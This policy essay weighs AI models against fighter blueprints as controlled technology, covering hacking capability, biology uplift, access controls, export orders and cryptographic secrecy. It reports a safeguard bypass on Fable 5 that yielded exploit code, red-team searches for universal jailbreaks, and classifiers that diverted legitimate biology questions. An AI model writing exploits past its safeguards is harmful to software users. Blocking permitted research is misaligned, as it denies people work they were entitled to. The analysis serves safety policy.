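An AI model usually designs a machine by proposing a shape, testing it in a simulation and using the results to revise it. In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds tested language models this way on the large rockets that hobbyists fly. The rocket had to reach a set altitude or, in a harder task, land at a set point. The models had a good deal of engineering knowledge but made poor use of the simulation results, and their designs stopped improving before they matched those of human experts. Simonds then trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model on such tasks, rewarding it for designs that did well in the simulator. It outperformed both the larger models and the experts.

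A model can probably learn to design things that a computer can score quickly and accurately, such as a hobby rocket, whose physics is fairly simple. A computer can't score a fighter's turbine blade this way, because an air force needs to know whether thousands of castings will survive hundreds of hours of heat, and the only sure way to find out is to cast them and run them. Language models have improved enormously since Simonds tested them, but these endurance tests still take just as long.

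*AI Agents in Engineering Design* (Elrefaie et al., 2025) describes a system that divided the early design of a car among several AI agents. The agents drew sketches, turned them into three-dimensional shapes and estimated how air would flow around them. Some steps that normally take days or weeks took minutes. Engineers and designers still worked alongside the agents, and the result was only a digital shape.

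In June 2024, the Dubai company LEAP 71 test-fired a small 3D-printed rocket engine that its software, Noyron, had designed in about two weeks. Noyron uses rules that the company's engineers wrote from their knowledge of heat, flow and manufacturing; it is not a language model. The engineers still needed an industrial metal printer and a professional test stand to make and test the engine.

None of these projects involved a whole aircraft. In each, AI shortened the computer work, which is the easier part of building a fighter to shorten. On this evidence, a general model helps a fighter designer in much the same way as good drafting software.

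### Help for novices and for experts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could ask AI models for help and one that had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed a core set of laboratory tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

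That is only somewhat reassuring, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They also tested models from mid-2025, which are more than a year out of date.

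Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Mythos 5 designed proteins at least as well as skilled people. It chose and ran the specialist software itself, recovered from mistakes, and produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. In another test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed models built for the task, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. The company says this is the simplest trait of the virus to predict, but warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

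The company ran these tests itself, and making a good prediction is far from producing a working pathogen, but the results are consistent with the trial. Novices fail mostly at laboratory work, where advice is of limited use, while a trained biologist with a laboratory can already do that work and might gain a great deal from better designs. AI may therefore make governments and well-funded groups more dangerous before it gives much help to a malicious amateur. Anthropic gives "well-resourced malicious actors" as one reason for restricting what its models will do in biology.

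### Attacks on software

A finished attack on software needs no laboratory or factory. The attacker has to find a flaw, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something its makers never allowed. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was good at both tasks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software, and automated tests had run that line five million times.

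Britain's AI Security Institute also had access to the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the simulated company network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected company.

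Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, treats the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes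 that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

An AI model that gets better at writing exploits becomes more dangerous even if it gets no better at finding software flaws. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see where the flaw was, and then they only need to write an exploit. The faster they can write it, the less time users have to install the patch.

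### Choosing who gets the model

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic provided Mythos Preview to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It did not publish the model or sell it to the public. This resembles a government selling fighter jets to its allies, except that a company chose the recipients.

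Early results showed how much work remains after a model finds a flaw. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had repaired 75, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

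In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's results are some evidence against that, since it found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold details, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but that reason no longer applies once the repair is released. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck still found many discrepancies in Anthropic's public list of discoveries, though it agreed that such tools are very useful for finding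 flaws.

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Eighteen days later, it decided that its own safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company launched the same model in two versions, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Fable 5 runs with separate AI systems called classifiers, which detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic switches some of these classifiers off for Mythos 5.

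Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a single method that would defeat all the safeguards against hacking and didn't find one, although the British institute made progress towards one in a short trial. The caution also hindered people trying to cure diseases, because at launch Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry, including theirs, to the weaker model.

Other companies have copied the approach. In early September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that trusted testers would get access to its strongest skills first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is meant to give defenders a head start. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August industry letter that calls this period "the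 defenders' window" and predicts more attacks within months. In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access for which security professionals can apply. This helps small security firms that would have been shut out in favor of big partners, but they still have to convince Anthropic that they are security firms.

### Export controls on a model

The US government has tried two ways of controlling who abroad can use a model. One was a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office, which treated model weights much like technical drawings. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It did not cover weights that anyone could already download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the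 rule, two days before most of its requirements would have taken effect.

Jared Kaplan says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less computation than the rule's threshold, so the rule would not have covered them. The rule also restricted model weights but not remote access to the models, so a company could have kept its weights in California and answered questions from users in Shanghai.

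In June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a power to tell a company that particular exports need a licence. The government had used the second power to stop chip sales, but never to control access to a model.

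A defence contractor can keep fighter drawings from foreigners because it knows who works with them. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some of the employees who had built and maintained the models were also foreigners.

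The order came after researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. If so, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model that day, and the order did not reduce that risk. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

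Officials had some reason to worry anyway. A method that gets past one filter may lead to others, and the model behind the filter was better at hacking than any other on the market. An unnamed White House official said that they had begged the company for hours to work with them first. But the government disclosed no specific threat, and people still disagree about why it issued the order. Some point to Anthropic's dealings with a South Korean telephone company, others to its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos for their own security.

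Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

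According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether an American company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. An answer containing a working exploit might reasonably count as a munition, but travel advice does not. Lutnick's order avoided the problem by restricting the whole model, which was simpler to write but also blocked harmless answers.

### Keeping a discovery secret

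Anthropic has handled its models' discoveries in cryptography in opposite ways, depending on who might be harmed. In July 2026 it published two new attacks. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could learn from them before anyone depended on the weak designs.

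The next discoveries did affect systems in use. On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some current cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to replace their encryption faster. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. In the first half of 2027, both plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses. They had expected this to take several years.

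They are also strengthening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Leahy's missing premise holds here. If a method for breaking encryption should stay secret, so should a tool that can quickly find it again, because hiding the method would otherwise achieve little.

The secret may not last. Two companies made the discovery independently, although the statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses, and it includes a warning that American laboratories are not the only ones. Suppose five other laboratories each had a 2 per cent chance per month of making the discovery. The secret would have about an even chance of lasting seven months, and a 9 per cent chance of lasting two years. The announcement may raise each laboratory's chance of success, since people search harder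 once they know there is something to find. But banks and hospitals were unlikely to replace their encryption early without being told why, so the companies had to reveal part of the secret for the delay to be useful.

The statement also makes a brief argument from competition, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to search for such discoveries, but a weaker reason to build ever stronger models for the search, because anyone who stole such a model would get the search tool as well as whatever it had found.

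### Fighter jets and operating systems

In late 2024, after news that Chinese military researchers had adapted an old Llama model, Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, discussed in his newsletter Hyperdimensional which kinds of technology a country can share with a rival. The United States would never sell an adversary its fighters or missiles, he wrote, but it already lets adversaries use the software they need to build their own. The Chinese army's computers presumably run Windows and Linux, and its researchers train models with PyTorch, a free toolkit from Meta.

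Ball thinks America has gained far more from sharing software openly than it has lost. Programmers everywhere learn English words because programming languages use them, and many share their work under licences that Americans wrote. He expected AI to behave more like other software than like weapons, though he said he could be wrong and that people who were certain of the opposite were guessing too. He accepted that frontier models might one day be too much like weapons to give away, but thought that in 2024 they were not yet useful or dangerous enough to justify withholding them.

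Ball was plainly right about the old Llama model. Whether his distinction lasts depends on how much of a missile designer's work the software can do. For an operating system like Linux, that share is small and hardly changes from year to year. But an AI model can do a larger share with each version, so it can start on one side of Ball's line and end up on the other.

The danger from a model that can design weapons depends on how much of a weapon's development is done on computers. If computer work takes up a third of the time needed to develop a fighter, and foundries, wind tunnels and test flights take up the rest, a model that did all the computer work instantly would shorten the programme by only a third. If computer work makes up 95 per cent of a software attack, the same model would cut a twenty-day job to one day. A single model can therefore be like a general-purpose tool for an aircraft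 designer but more like a weapon for a hacker.

Anthropic's classifiers are an attempt to sell a model's useful abilities without its dangerous ones. They only work while the company runs the model itself. Someone who publishes the weights gives away all of the model's abilities together, so the decision to publish has to depend on the most dangerous one. Ball's strongest objection is that withholding the weights may be futile. He pointed out that small models were becoming surprisingly capable, and if a dangerous model can run on a laptop, governments will struggle to control its spread. Even then, a delay would be useful because it would give time to strengthen defences.

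Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares today's frontier models to aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if built badly. He wants outside experts to test the models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules. The two comparisons suggest different kinds of control, since aviation regulators mostly check whether a product is safe to use, while nuclear inspectors check who possesses the material. Aviation-style control also depends on the government being able to withdraw an unsafe product from use.

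### A blueprint and a model compared

| | Blueprint of a fighter | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of designs | One | Any within its ability that the company allows | Any within its ability |
| Help with production | Fixed instructions | Answers questions, within limits | Answers questions |
| Safeguards | Secrecy only | Filters, account checks, trained refusals | Trained refusals, which users can remove |
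| Benefit to defenders | Small | Large for those whom the company admits | Large for anyone able to run it |
| Recall | Impossible after publication | Possible within hours | Impossible after publication |

The number of designs matters for review. A censor can read a whole blueprint, but nobody can read everything a model might write, so testers have to sample its answers. If they make 1,000 typical requests and get no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could then give up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. This estimate applies only to typical requests, and an attacker would choose the requests most likely to work.

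A model can also help after the design is finished by answering a builder's questions, which a stolen drawing cannot do. Mitsubishi had to ask Lockheed about the F-16 data, but a builder with a good model could ask the model instead. The answers might be wrong, since the model has no first-hand information about the workshop, and Hong and colleagues found only a modest benefit from this kind of help in 2025.

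Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, which run as separate programs on Anthropic's computers, so they would not prevent misuse of the model if its weights were published. Someone who stole the weights would have something very close to Mythos 5, and would need to train it further only to remove the refusals Anthropic built into the model itself.

A more durable safeguard is never to teach the model the dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' other abilities hardly suffered, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. But a model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because skill at programming covers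 much of what a hacker needs, and few people would want a model that could not program.

Defenders gain little from the plans of a fighter jet unless they own the plane or expect to fight it. They gain much more from a model that finds flaws in software, since they can fix the flaws. Defenders benefit less in biology, where Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be much worse. A laboratory that learns of a dangerous new virus from a model cannot protect everyone overnight. A model equally skilled in both fields might make software safer but the public less safe, and whoever publishes its weights cannot separate the two effects.

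The clearest advantage of a closed model is that its developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in one evening. But withdrawal stops only new answers. An exploit that Fable 5 wrote on 11 June still worked on the 13th if nobody had repaired the flaw, and switching off the service would not have disabled a stolen copy of the weights. An open model can't be withdrawn, but it becomes less useful to hackers as people repair the flaws it can find. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous until people had a vaccine, a treatment or a way to stop the pathogen from spreading.
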